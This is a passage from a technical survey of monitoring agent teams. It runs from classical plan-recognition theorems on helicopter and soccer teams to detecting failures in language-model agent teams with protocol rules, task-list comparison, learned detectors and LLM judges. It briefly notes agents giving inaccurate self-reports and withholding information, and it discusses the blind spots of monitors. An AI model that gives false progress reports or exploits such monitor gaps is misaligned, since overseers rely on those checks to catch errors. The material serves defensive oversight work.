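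The theorem covers only detection. A scout whose radio is dead can detect that it has missed the way-point and correct its own course, but it may have no way to tell anyone else.

### Checking a team before it starts

Which agents are key depends on the plans, so a designer can look for them before the team starts work. Kaminka and Tambe suggest marking every pair of plans that has no key agent as a "risky point" and requiring the agents to send a message there. Each agent can also check during the run which plans its actions would suggest to an observer, and send a message when they suggest more than one.

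Kaminka and Bowling point out that any agent can become a key agent by communicating its state. The designer can therefore make two plans distinguishable by adding one well-placed message, without changing what the agents do.

For the invented coding team, the designer could write down what the tool log would show at each stage:

| Agent | Plan | Build | Review | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Edits the interface file | Idle | Idle | Merges changes |
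| Coders | Read the interface file | Edit code | Idle | Idle |
| Reviewer | Idle | Idle | Writes comments | Idle |

Every pair of stages has a key agent, one whose behaviour differs between the two. The planner's behaviour distinguishes Plan and Merge from each other and from Build and Review. The coders' behaviour distinguishes Build from Review, and so does the reviewer's. Some of these differences take a while to show. For example, a coder that has made no edits for a minute may have finished building or may be waiting for a test to run.

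The check finds a more serious problem when the designer includes the version of the interface file, which the team must also agree on. Building with version 1 and building with version 2 are then different plans. In both, the coders edit code while the planner and the reviewer are idle, so there is no key agent. This is a risky point, and the designer should require each coder to announce the version number when it starts to build.

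The check takes little time for small teams. Four plans make six pairs and 40 make 780, which a program can go through easily once someone has described the behaviours. Describing them accurately is the hard part. If the designer writes that the scout always flies in Wait, but the scout sometimes lands to hide, the landing can cause false alarms.

### Larger teams

With more agents, the monitor has more combinations to consider and each agent can see a smaller part of the team.

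RESL avoids storing every combination by keeping a separate list of plans for each agent, but searching the combinations for the most coherent one can still take exponential time. Kaminka and Bowling's YOYO algorithm avoids this search by representing only hypotheses in which the team agrees, as Overseer's YOYO\* does. It reports a disagreement when none of these hypotheses fits the observed behaviour.

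Their soccer players illustrate how this works. When the referee stops the game, all the players should switch from a plan called Play to one called Interrupt, in which they stand still at fixed positions. Some players don't hear the referee and carry on. Suppose a defender has switched to Interrupt and sees a forward running towards the opponents' goal:

1. The defender's copy of YOYO marks Interrupt as fitting and Play as not fitting, because the defender knows its own plan.
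2. The forward's run fits Attack, so YOYO marks Attack as fitting and Interrupt as not fitting.
3. Attack is part of Play, so YOYO moves up the plan tree and marks Play as fitting.
4. The whole team should share either Play or Interrupt, but both now carry contradictory marks. YOYO reports a disagreement.

YOYO also records when each observation arrived. Otherwise, the forward's marks could overwrite the defender's, and the contradiction would disappear.

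Kaminka and Bowling compared the two programs on randomly generated problems with up to 3,000 agents, using 30 problems for each team size. With 3,000 agents, RESL took 400 to 650 seconds of processor time in three of the four test domains, while YOYO took less than half a second. In the fourth domain, a simplified version of soccer in which the monitor had no uncertainty, RESL's processor time grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

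RESL was much slower than YOYO, but its running times show that the exponential worst case didn't occur. Even with only two possible plans each, 3000 agents would have $2^{3000}$ combinations of plans, which no computer could go through in eleven minutes. Kaminka and Bowling describe the measured growth only as non-linear.

In exchange for its speed, YOYO can report only that the team disagrees, not which agents are involved or how far the disagreement extends. To find out, an operator has to reconstruct the hypotheses for individual agents. Unlike RESL, which allows either policy, YOYO also supports only the optimistic policy, so a single monitor that uses it can miss disagreements.

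Limited visibility is harder to overcome. Each agent must at least watch a teammate or be watched by one, because otherwise it could change its plan unnoticed. Theorem 4 also requires every member to watch every key agent. In the choice between Play and Interrupt, all the players are key agents, because anyone can tell a running player from one standing still. All the players would therefore have to watch each other, but a simulated player can typically see only two or three teammates at a time.

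Kaminka and Bowling relaxed this condition. For each pair of plans that includes its own current plan, an agent that is not a key agent for the pair has to watch only one of the pair's key agents. The key agents still have to watch one another. Kaminka's 2008 paper proves that detection remains sound and complete under the relaxed condition.

Kaminka also proves that a single member doing all the monitoring can watch only the key agents and still detect every disagreement it would have detected by watching the whole team. If a teammate's behaviour fits both the monitor's own plan and another one, a monitor using the optimistic policy assumes that the teammate shares its plan, so watching that teammate reveals no disagreement. This proof also depends on the strong assumption about behaviour. Suppose a teammate's actions in plan P could also mean R, and its actions in plan Q could also mean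 R. The teammate isn't a key agent for P and Q, because an observer might guess R in both cases. Yet a monitor in P would notice if the teammate were in Q, since P is not among the possible explanations for its actions, and a monitor that ignored the teammate would miss this disagreement.

The researchers reconstructed who could see whom in thousands of situations from simulated soccer games, and even the relaxed condition held in only about 5% of them. They believe it would be enough for each key agent to watch, or be watched by, one other key agent. That would cover more than 70% of the situations, but Kaminka still presents it as a conjecture in 2008. Without a proof, the team would need some communication in most game situations to be sure of detecting every disagreement.

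### Plans that must differ

Some relationships require agents to execute different plans, as with the helicopters that must not fire at the same time. The monitor can still compare the agents' plans, but it raises the alarm when two plans are the same.

This reverses the effect of the two policies. Suppose a soccer player in the Defend plan sees a teammate who should be attacking linger in their own half. The teammate may be waiting for the ball, or may have joined the defenders by mistake. The most coherent hypothesis is that both players are in Defend, which is now a failure, so choosing it raises an alarm. The least coherent hypothesis is that the teammate is in Attack, and choosing it raises no alarm.

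Kaminka and Tambe prove both halves of this reversal for a group in which no two agents may execute the same plan. By Theorem 5, choosing the least coherent hypothesis is sound. If all *n* agents are following different plans, the correct hypothesis contains *n* plans and has the lowest possible coherence, 1. Any hypothesis the monitor chooses must then also contain *n* different plans, so the monitor raises no alarm.

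Theorem 6 shows that choosing the most coherent hypothesis is complete, meaning that the monitor detects every case in which agents share a plan. If two of the *n* agents share a plan, the correct hypothesis contains fewer than *n* plans. The most coherent hypothesis contains no more plans than the correct one, so it also assigns the same plan to at least two agents, and the monitor raises the alarm. Both theorems again require the monitor to consider the plan that each agent is actually following.

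The researchers could not extend Theorem 4 to mutual exclusion and left this to future work. A key agent can prove that two plans differ, because its behaviour rules one of them out. Proving that two agents are following the same plan would require ruling out every alternative for both, which a few clear differences in behaviour don't do. To prevent two agents from doing something at once, an operator may do better to use a software lock, which only one agent can hold at a time.

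### When everyone agrees and the task fails

In case 8, all three pilots fly on past the way-point, and the optimistic policy correctly raises no alarm because they agree. Completeness in Theorems 2 and 4 means detecting every disagreement, so adding watchers or key agents doesn't help detect a failure that the whole team shares.

The pessimistic policy does raise an alarm in case 8, but for a disagreement that doesn't exist. Attacker 1 suspects that the scout is in Wait. If it asks, the scout will truthfully answer that it is in Fly, and attacker 1 will dismiss the alarm. The helicopters will then keep flying towards the enemy, even though the check worked as intended.

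An agreement check also doesn't show which side of a disagreement is right. In cases 4, 6 and 7, two of the three pilots have missed the way-point. If the team settled disagreements by majority vote, the pilot that had correctly switched to Wait would go back to Fly. All three pilots would then agree on the wrong plan, and the monitor could no longer detect the failure.

To catch shared failures, a monitor needs a standard outside the team, such as a map, a time limit for each plan, or a test of the result. Kaminka and Tambe cite Lynne Parker's 1993 experiments, in which robots had to keep a formation. She concluded that the most fault-tolerant strategy was for the robots to monitor both one another and their progress towards the goal. Monitoring both seems especially advisable for language-model agents, which may all misread an instruction in the same way, as some did on Bun.

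### Subteams and changing groups

The theorems apply to simple teams, but few large teams are simple. In soccer, for instance, attackers and defenders are supposed to follow different team plans. Kaminka and Tambe's comparison procedure can allow for this by checking whether two agents belong to different subteams at the current level of the tree. The monitor can then treat each subteam as a simple team for the plans its members share.

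This works only if the monitor's membership list is correct. If the team moves a player from midfield to defence without telling the monitor, the monitor will report a disagreement between that player and the midfielders. Theorem 1 doesn't rule out this false alarm, because the player and the midfielders no longer have to share a plan.

When no list of groups is available, a monitor can try to infer them. *Towards Dynamic Tracking of Multi-Agents Teams* (Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, 2007) describes a method for spotting suspicious behaviour among people in an airport. The method groups people whose actions fit the same steps, splits a group when its members' actions diverge, and merges groups when their actions converge. In one example, 25 passengers have been through the X-ray machine with their bags. Twenty-four go on to the gate and one returns to the line, so the method places this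 passenger in a separate group.

The method flags a small group that has split off only if it has stayed apart for a set number of observations and the rest of the original group is several times larger. The operator has to choose both thresholds. A group's history can also explain behaviour that looks wrong. If a passenger leaves the security line for the restroom and rejoins a friend in the middle of the line, a monitor that has recorded them together earlier needn't report her for cutting in.

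Without a prior agreement to check against, the monitor is no longer guaranteed to be sound. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka acknowledge that their method can't determine for certain that a split is an anomaly. The minority may be doing what it should, and the rule about size would not have caught the failures in which most of the helicopters missed the way-point.

### Actions outside the plan tree

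All six theorems fail if an agent can follow a plan that is missing from the tree, because the monitor then can't consider the correct hypothesis.

Completeness fails even if the tree lacks only one plan. Suppose the programmer forgot to include Halt. The team is in Wait, and headquarters orders one attacker to halt. The scout, which is the monitor, sees both attackers on the ground, and the only plan in its tree that fits a landed attacker is Wait. Its only team hypothesis is that everyone is in Wait, so even the pessimistic policy produces no alarm.

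Soundness can also fail. Suppose the three pilots agree on a plan that isn't in the monitor's tree, in which one attacker lands to check a faulty sensor while the other circles overhead. In every plan in the tree, both attackers fly or both land, so no single plan fits what they are doing. An outside monitor therefore raises a false alarm, even though the pilots are all following the same plan.

Adding a plan called "something else" that fits any behaviour would make an outside monitor useless, even though the conditions of the theorems would still hold. The optimistic policy would never raise an alarm, because the monitor would always have a hypothesis in which the whole team was doing "something else" together. The pessimistic policy would almost always raise one, because the monitor could assign one agent to an ordinary plan and another to "something else". A team member that knows its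 own plan would still notice some disagreements, but it would treat two teammates who were improvising in completely different ways as if they agreed.

If an agent's actions fit nothing in the tree, the monitor can still report that. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka describe a version of their approach in which the plan library contains only normal behaviour, and the monitor treats everything else as abnormal. They recommend it where recordings of normal behaviour are plentiful and those of suspicious behaviour are rare, which is true of most working teams. The monitor should label this alarm differently from a disagreement, because the agent may have left the team's plan, or it may have found a sensible way to do its job that the designer hadn't thought of.

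Improvised behaviour that resembles a permitted plan is harder to catch. In the invented coding team, an empty placeholder would look like ordinary editing during Build. To catch it, the designer has to describe the permitted plans in more detail, so that a step in the tree specifies what the edit must achieve as well as where the agent may make it.

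## Monitoring language-model agents that plan as they go

The helicopter pilots chose among plans that a programmer had written before take-off. A language-model agent usually starts with a goal and some instructions, writes its own list of steps, and changes the list as it learns more. A coder that finds a broken test may add steps that nobody foresaw. An operator can set the stages of the work in advance, as in the invented coding team, but can't list everything the agents may do within a stage. The proofs of sound and complete detection require the monitor to consider the plan that an agent is actually following, and it can't be sure of doing that when agents write their own plans.

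The monitor can still compare behaviour with rules that hold whatever the plan is, and with any records the operator has of earlier runs. The agents also write down much of their planning during the run, so the monitor can compare what they do with what they planned. Another option is to give the trace to a second language model and ask whether anything is wrong.

### What goes wrong in these teams

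Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, compiled MAST, a widely used catalogue of failures. They collected traces from seven popular frameworks for building agent teams. With six expert annotators, they developed the categories from about 150 traces instead of starting with a fixed list. Several annotators labelled the same traces separately, and the group refined the definitions until the labels largely matched, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 means no more agreement than chance, 1 means perfect agreement). They then had OpenAI's o1 label the full collection of 1,642 traces using these definitions.

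| Category | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role (1.5%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Acting differently from one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) |
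| Task verification | 23.5% | Verifying incorrectly (9.1%), verifying too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

An earlier version of the work gave 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% for the three categories, and some papers, including *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), still quote those figures.

The largest item in the middle category, acting differently from one's own reasoning, needs only one agent, although the category sounds like the team failures of the older theory. Disobeying a role, failing to ask, ignoring input and withholding information clearly concern a relationship between agents, and they add up to about 11%. Drifting, restarting and not knowing when to stop can be one agent's fault or a breakdown of agreement. Including them all brings the total to about 33%. An agreement check can't detect most verification failures, because a team can agree entirely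 that broken work is finished.

These shares may not apply to teams whose members have separate context windows. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the MAST traces come from systems with a shared orchestrator and workspace, and argues that losing the history, restarting the conversation and repeating steps do not arise when each agent has its own context. Those three make up about a fifth of the failures in MAST. The claim about repetition is surprising, because an agent can also repeat its own steps.

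Agent teams seldom correct their own failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, annotated by AI tools. In most of them, the trace already contained evidence that would have stopped the failure if the agents had used it. An agent detected the problem in a third of the runs, but the response never removed the error from the team's work. An outside monitor could help in such runs even if it saw only what the agents had seen.

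### A coder with an outdated specification

The following invented failure of the coding team is useful for comparing methods. In version 1 of the interface file, the web page requests an invoice by its date. The planner then finds that a customer can have two invoices with the same date.

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Both coders read version 1 and write their task lists |
| 10 | The planner issues version 2, in which the page requests an invoice by its number, and tells both coders |
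| 11 | Coder A opens version 2, while Coder B replies "Understood" without opening it |
| 12 | Coder B edits the page, which still requests invoices by date |
| 25 | Both coders submit their work |
| 40 | The combined program fails its tests, because the reviewer has overlooked the mismatch |

Coder B's own tests pass at minute 25 because it wrote them for version 1. Nothing about Coder B's work looks wrong by itself. A monitor that raises the alarm at minute 12 prevents almost half an hour of useless work.

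### Checking the trace against a protocol

The operator doesn't need to know the coders' plans to require that nobody build to an outdated file. Runtime verification means checking such rules automatically against a trace, often while the run is still going on. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses metric first-order temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order and timing of events. In a simplified form of that language, the rule for the coders is

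$$\mathrm{edit}(c)\wedge\big(\neg\,\mathrm{newer}\;\mathsf{S}\;\mathrm{issue}(v)\big)\;\rightarrow\;\blacklozenge\,\mathrm{read}(c,v)$$

$\mathsf{S}$ means "since" and $\blacklozenge$ means "at some earlier point". The bracketed part is true when the planner has issued version *v* and has not issued a newer one since. The whole formula means that if coder *c* edits code while *v* is the current version, *c* must already have read *v*.

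The monitor only needs to store the current version and the last version each coder opened. At minute 12, the current version is 2 but Coder B last opened version 1, so the monitor raises the alarm at the first edit. The "first-order" part of the logic lets one rule cover every coder and every version, and the "metric" part adds time limits, such as two minutes to open a new version. Simpler temporal logics can't count, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that without extensions they can't express, for example, a limit on the rate of false alarms over a period.

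*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) explains that filters that inspect one action at a time miss this kind of failure because the violation lies in a combination of steps, each of which may be harmless. For example, Coder B is allowed to edit the page, and the planner is allowed to replace the file.

Businesses have long used a related method called conformance checking to find out whether staff follow procedures. It takes an event log and a model of the intended process, and reports where they differ. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) lists three main groups of techniques, based on rules, on replaying the log through the model, and on alignment. Alignment places the trace next to the permitted sequence that fits it best:

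| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Issue version 2 | A reads it | B reads it | B edits |
| Observed | Issue version 2 | A reads it | (missing) | B edits |

The gap shows what Coder B left out. Many alignment methods also calculate a fitness score, which is 1 minus the fraction of possible mismatches that occurred. Here there is one mismatch out of a possible seven, so the fitness is 0.86. If the same gap occurs in a trace of 100 events, the fitness is above 0.99. A high score can hide a serious gap, so an operator should set the alarm on particular gaps rather than on the score.

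The choice of events also affects which failures a conformance check can detect. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) applies conformance checking to a payment system by comparing which agent hands over to which. A run in which A hands over to B and B to C gives the pairs (A, B) and (B, C), and a missing pair reveals a skipped hand-off. This check would miss the coding team's failure, because the planner hands work to Coder B and Coder B hands it to the reviewer as it should, even though the work is based on the wrong file.

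A protocol can also prevent the failure. *Concordat* (2026) builds on session types, a method that derives each participant's permitted messages from one protocol for the whole group. It enforces the protocol by changing the tools offered to the model at each turn. In the coding team, the framework could withhold the editing tool from Coder B until Coder B has opened version 2.

Soundness and completeness can be proved for a detector when the property it checks is narrow enough. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs of both for detectors of certain conflicts between agents working at the same time. As with the helicopter theorems, the guarantee holds only if the real system matches the formal model.

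The difficulty in practice is writing rules that describe correct work accurately. Elina (2026) is unusually candid about the results for *Maat*, a program that checks each hand-off between agents against a versioned contract, without using a language model, and stops the run when it finds a violation. Elina, who works for the company SynWe and keeps secret how the program works, tested it in six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents each. The 522 trials contained planted errors, such as an unauthorised discount, and all the agents ran on one model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

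Maat stopped 94 runs, and 35 of those stops were false alarms. In runs that finished or that Maat stopped for a verified error, the average quality score rose by 8% to 29% in five workflows and by under 1% in software development. If the false stops are counted as failed work, four of the six workflows did worse with Maat than without it. The first version of the article reported gains in all six because three scoring programs had counted false alarms as successes. Elina traced the false alarms to bugs in the checking program. She has since fixed the bugs, but so far has tested the fixes only on saved outputs.

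A fixed rule is consistent, so it also repeats its errors. The weak result in software development is partly encouraging, because Elina designed that workflow so that agents could return repeatedly to the original specification, and expected this redundancy to leave less for an outside check to catch. The operator of the coding team could apply the same idea by having both coders reopen the interface file before each new part of the work.

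### Comparing the agents' task lists

Many frameworks give an agent a tool for keeping a task list, and every change to the list then appears in the log. A monitor can recover the agent's current plan from the newest list and any later messages. Unlike the helicopter monitor, it doesn't need a library that already contains the plan. It can proceed as follows:

1. It takes each agent's latest task list and the step marked as current.
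2. It looks for later messages that change the plan, such as the announcement of version 2.
3. It picks out what the agents are supposed to share, which in this team is the stage and the version of the interface file.
4. It compares these entries and reports any difference that lasts longer than a set time.

The last step needs a delay because a change of plan never reaches everyone at once. At minute 10, the planner has moved to version 2 and both coders are still on version 1, as they should be. Without a delay, the monitor would raise a false alarm about Coder A, which catches up a minute later. With a two-minute delay, the monitor raises the alarm about Coder B at minute 12. A coder waiting for a long test to finish may need more time.

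Comparing whole plans is harder. *SEPM* (2026), a method for coordinating agent teams, measures how far an agent's own plan has moved from the plan it was assigned. It counts the differences in steps and in the dependencies between steps, and divides by the combined size of the plans. If *A* and *E* are the steps and dependencies in the agent's plan, and *A′* and *E′* those in the assigned plan, one measure of this form is

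$$D=\frac{|A\,\triangle\,A'|+|E\,\triangle\,E'|}{|A|+|A'|+|E|+|E'|}$$

where $\triangle$ picks out the entries that appear in only one of the two plans. Suppose Coder B should request the invoice by number, add a download button and run the tests, in that order. Compare its outdated plan with a correct one that merely splits the button into two steps:

| Coder B's plan | Differences | Combined size | *D* |
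|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the invoice by date | 4 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Correct, with the button split into two steps | 8 | 12 | 0.67 |

Any threshold that catches the outdated plan also flags the harmless one. Language-model agents constantly split, merge and rename steps, so a monitor that relied on this measure alone would raise many false alarms.

*SEPM* also compares the agents' goals, partly by their wording, and looks for facts on which the agents hold conflicting evidence. Comparing facts works much better for detecting the outdated specification. If asked which version of the interface is current, the planner and Coder A would answer 2 and Coder B would answer 1, regardless of how they had arranged their steps. When *SEPM* finds such a conflict, a manager agent resolves it and sends the correction to the affected agents.

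*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) studies the same problem in a pair of agents. The acting agent can follow the step it was given and still misunderstand the state of the task. Comparing the two agents' descriptions of that state does not require knowing the correct answer. The paper adds that agreement does not ensure correctness. This is the old problem of three pilots flying past the way-point together. Both papers test whether these comparisons improve a team's work, not how often a monitor misses failures or raises false alarms.

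A task list is also a self-report, so it may be inaccurate or vague. Coder B might write "switched to version 2" without switching, or list only "build the page". *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) recommends checking such claims against the tool calls, checking whether subagents write their own plans, and judging each agent against its own stated commitments.

If the lists have a field for the interface version, comparing them takes almost no computation. If they contain only prose, a language model has to work out whether "use the new lookup" means version 2, so the method needs the extra computation of a language-model judge and is prone to the same errors.

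### Learning what normal runs look like

A monitor can also learn from earlier runs, as Overseer learned when to expect messages. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) records which action directly followed which in successful traces and turns the result into a small network of states. If a new run takes a path that isn't in the network, the monitor can predict failure or stop the run. Building the network takes milliseconds and needs no examples of failure.

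*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses more of a run's structure. Its detector turns the run into a graph whose nodes are steps, such as tool calls and messages, and whose edges record the order of steps, delegation between agents, communication and data flow. Two neural networks then convert the graph into a list of numbers, $z(G)$. One encodes what each step was, and the other encodes the graph's shape, such as how many connections each step has.

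The networks see no real failures in training. For each normal run, the researchers' program generates harmless variants, for instance by reordering independent steps. It also generates faulty ones by making a single small change, such as deleting a hand-off or extending a series of retries. The networks learn to place the harmless variants near the original and the faulty ones far away. The program then sorts the normal runs into 150 clusters with centres $c_k$, and scores a new run by its distance from the nearest centre:

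$$S(G)=\min_{k}\,\lVert z(G)-c_k\rVert^2$$

The detector raises the alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that about 1% of normal training runs would exceed. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the 150 cluster centres with one, it caught about a third fewer failures, presumably because agents have many normal ways of working.

After training on 4,494 normal runs, Skynet raised about five false alarms in 562 further normal runs, or 0.89%. It caught all 200 failed runs in one collection and 83% of 497 attacks and failures in another. It can also score a run after every step, which took 5 to 100 milliseconds on average.

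These results probably overstate how well the detector works. The normal runs come from household, science and shopping simulations, while the failed runs come from other groups' collections. A detector can do well on such a test by recognising where a trace came from. A fairer test would use successful and failed runs of the same team on the same tasks, although Zhang and colleagues present the separate origins as a safeguard against designing the test to suit the detector.

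In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) built escape rooms in which a team of agents must choose puzzles in the right order and solve each one through a chain of actions. Because a program generates the rooms, the correct result of every action is known, and the program can label each action without human help. The researchers collected 5,200 traces from teams running on five models, then tested 25 detectors on 17,180 actions, about a fifth of which were wrong.

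Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong action a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A detector with an AUROC of 0.5 does no better than guessing.

| Detector | Training examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, a language model reading the trace | None | 0.54–0.60 |
| TAM, a graph method | Normal actions only | 0.42 |
| DOMINANT, a graph method | Normal actions only | 0.70 |
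| G-Safeguard, a graph method for agent teams | 5% of the wrong actions labelled | 0.80 |
| XGBoost, a general method based on decision trees | All actions labelled | 0.88 |

The best detector was a general-purpose method given plenty of labelled examples, which an operator of a new team won't have. Graphs helped in some cases, but whether a detector uses them is a poor guide to how well it works.

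The detailed results suggest that outdated plans are hard to catch. Detectors averaged 0.51 on the action in which the team chose its next puzzle, which requires planning ahead. They were also slightly worse at catching an error when it started a chain than when it occurred alone. They did better on errors in the middle of a chain, after the damage had begun to accumulate.

A failure detector can also score well for trivial reasons. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that much of the reported performance of failure detectors comes from patterns that can be detected without a model, such as failed runs being longer. Run length can't help at minute 12, because nobody knows yet how long the run will be.

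Some failures change an agent's behaviour quickly. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor that adds up deviations from healthy behaviour and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. The threshold was set to allow 5% false alarms on validation runs. In example runs of a small model with real tools, the researchers planted several kinds of failure, including looping and drifting from the goal, and the monitor raised the alarm one step after each began.

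Coder B does not visibly loop or drift. It edits, tests and submits, as coders do in successful runs, so a model of single agents would miss the failure. A model of the whole team might have learned that both coders open each new version of the specification before they edit again, but only if earlier runs included specification changes. It would then raise the alarm at minute 12. Otherwise, the first unusual event is the failed test at minute 40. Such a model takes little computation, but collecting thousands of runs may cost more than the work the team is meant to do.

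### Having a language model read the trace

A language-model judge receives the trace, or part of it, and a question about what went wrong. Cemri and colleagues tested o1 as a judge before they relied on its labels. They gave it definitions of the 14 failure modes and some labelled examples, and it agreed with human annotators on 94% of the decisions about whether a mode was present. It found 77% of the failures the annotators had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported matched theirs.

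Most failure modes are absent from most traces, which makes 94% accuracy easier to reach. Together, the three figures imply that always answering "no failure" would have been right about 84% of the time. The judge is good enough for estimating which failures are common, although its errors affect the shares in MAST. It misses nearly a quarter of all failures, so a monitor with the same miss rate would need support from other methods.

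The best argument for a judge is that it can use evidence nobody prepared for it. It needs no plan library, numbered versions or records of earlier runs. If the planner had merely written "let's look invoices up by number instead", a judge could compare that sentence with Coder B's code and detect the conflict. It can also recognise a failure the operator never thought to write a rule against.

The judge needs to see the trace as well as the outcome to do this. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes an agent that answers the same question about some code twice. It searches and reads the relevant files in one run and opens no files in the other, but its answers are identical. A judge that saw only the answers would rate the runs equally. Similarly, a judge that saw only Coder B's passing tests at minute 25 would approve the work.

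Judges can also catch failures that cheaper monitors miss, and vice versa. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* compares its monitor with a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the same set of real traces and finds that they miss different kinds of failure. It therefore treats the judge as a second layer that the monitor can call.

The first objection to judges is that they can be unreliable. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) argues that judges report problems that don't exist, are biased when assessing their own advice and can give different verdicts on the same trace. Giving the judge a list of criteria reduces these errors, but the judge can still misapply the list. Gemma 4's low scores in the escape rooms also suggest that judges are unreliable, though judging single actions is harder than labelling a whole run, and stronger models may do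 better. For one version of Gemma, the score also varied by almost 0.38 depending on which model had produced the trace.

*trajectory-judge* (2026) tests judges by planting faults in the traces of a fixed, correct agent. It warns that recall can overstate how well a judge detects faults unless the test pairs each faulty trace with the same trace without the fault. A judge that flags both traces hasn't detected the fault, but its flag on the faulty one still raises its recall.

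Judges may also make the same errors as the agents they watch. Elina gives this as a reason for keeping language models out of Maat but does not measure how often it happens. The concern is plausible, since a judge that runs on the same model as a coder may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Suppose the coders misread an instruction in 10 runs, and the judge misses a fifth of the errors when it reads the instruction correctly. If it always reads the instruction correctly, it misses two of the ten errors. If it shares the misreading in half the runs, it misses all five errors in those runs and one of the other five, for a total of six.

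A judge can catch errors even when it runs on the same model as the coder, as Claude did when it reviewed Claude's work on Bun. An operator can copy two of Sumner's measures by hiding the coder's reasoning from the judge, so that a persuasive but wrong explanation can't influence it, and by telling the judge exactly what to reject. The operator can also use a judge model from another company, although models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes.

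Coder B's failure is a favourable case because it comes from outdated information rather than a misreading. A judge given the current interface file has information that Coder B did not use. If the judge is given only Coder B's own record, it will find that the code matches the version 1 recorded there and report no problem.

Detectors based on language models are also expensive. In the escape rooms, they cost about a hundred times as much as conventional ones. Reading the trace more often adds to the cost. Suppose a run has 200 steps of 1,000 tokens each. Reading the finished trace once takes 200,000 tokens, but rereading everything so far after each step takes about 20 million. The judge could read only the new part each time, but then the message about version 2 may no longer be in its context when Coder B edits the page.

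*BRA-Audit* (2026) reduces how much the judge has to read by inspecting a run only at chosen points. It represents messages, tool results and other intermediate products as a graph of their dependencies. At each chosen point, the judge reads the relevant material produced since the previous one. If it finds no problem, that point becomes a trusted starting point for the next inspection. Otherwise, the system can block the work or roll it back. In the coding team, the obvious point to inspect is each coder's first edit after the planner issues a new version. A judge that compares this edit with the current file can catch Coder B at minute 12 with one short reading.

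### When the coder has opened the new file

Now suppose Coder B opens version 2 at minute 11 but keeps working through the task list it wrote from version 1. Coder B has followed the rule about reading the file, so the protocol monitor raises no alert.

*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that share a stored memory. One agent retrieves the latest plan for an order and the latest requirement, then ships the order according to the plan. Each entry is up to date, but the plan predates the change in the requirement. The remedy is to record which versions a plan was based on and compare them with the current versions before acting.

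The coding team's framework can do this without asking Coder B, because it already logs when Coder B last changed its task list and when Coder B opened version 2. A second rule can require every coder to revise or confirm its list after opening a new version and before the next edit. Some confirmations will be unnecessary, for instance when the change affects only the server, but each takes just one short message.

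| Method | Coder B never opens version 2 | Coder B opens it but keeps the old list | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol rules | Minute 12 | Minute 12 with the second rule, otherwise missed | Writing the rules and keeping them correct |
| Task lists | Minute 12 | Minute 12 if the list names its version | A version field, or a language model to interpret prose |
| Learned patterns | Minute 12 if earlier runs included such changes, otherwise minute 40 | Probably minute 40 | Many recorded runs |
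| Language-model judge | At its next reading, if it has the current file | The same | Tokens for every reading |

Coder B could still confirm its list without properly checking it. Only the judge, or a test written for version 2, would then detect that the page requests invoices by date. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* uses a monitor that looks for warning signs in the trace and consults a language model only when it finds one. That approach would suit this team. The new version can serve as the warning sign, calling for two short readings, one for each coder.

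## Finding the agent and the step at fault

An alarm at minute 12 shows the operator that members of the coding team are using different versions of the interface. Repairing the work still requires diagnosis, which means finding out which agent is using the wrong version and why. If nobody notices the mismatch until the combined program fails its tests at minute 40, the cause could be anywhere in the trace. Researchers on language-model agents use the term "failure attribution" for trying to identify the agent and the step that caused the task to fail.

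### Why a wrong guess can still raise the right alarm

A disagreement alarm is correct whenever the agents' plans differ, so many wrong guesses about what those plans are still lead to a correct alarm. For example, the scout was right to raise the alarm when its message got lost, although it guessed that the attackers were halting when they were waiting.

But waiting and halting call for different repairs. If the attackers are waiting, the scout should send its message again. If they are halting, the scout may have missed an order from headquarters and should perhaps land too. Both hypotheses had the same coherence, so the monitor chose between them at random and could diagnose the same failure correctly in one run and wrongly in the next.

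### Working out what the agents believe

Kaminka and Tambe diagnose a disagreement by looking for a difference in belief that would make agents choose different plans. The monitor can't read its teammates' beliefs, so it infers them from their plans, which is called belief ascription. It uses two rules:

- An agent that is still executing a plan believes that the plan's termination conditions are false, since it would otherwise have ended the plan.
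- An agent that has just begun a plan believes that the plan's preconditions are true, since it would otherwise not have chosen the plan.

The rule about preconditions is only a heuristic. A precondition can stop being true soon after the agent starts a plan, so the monitor has to recognise the plan as soon as the agent switches to it.

Take the attacker that missed the way-point and is now watching its teammate land. Its own plan, Fly, ends when it sees the enemy, detects the way-point or receives an order to halt. None of these has happened, so its relevant beliefs are

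$$B_1=\{\neg\text{WayPoint},\ \neg\text{Enemy},\ \neg\text{HaltOrder}\}$$

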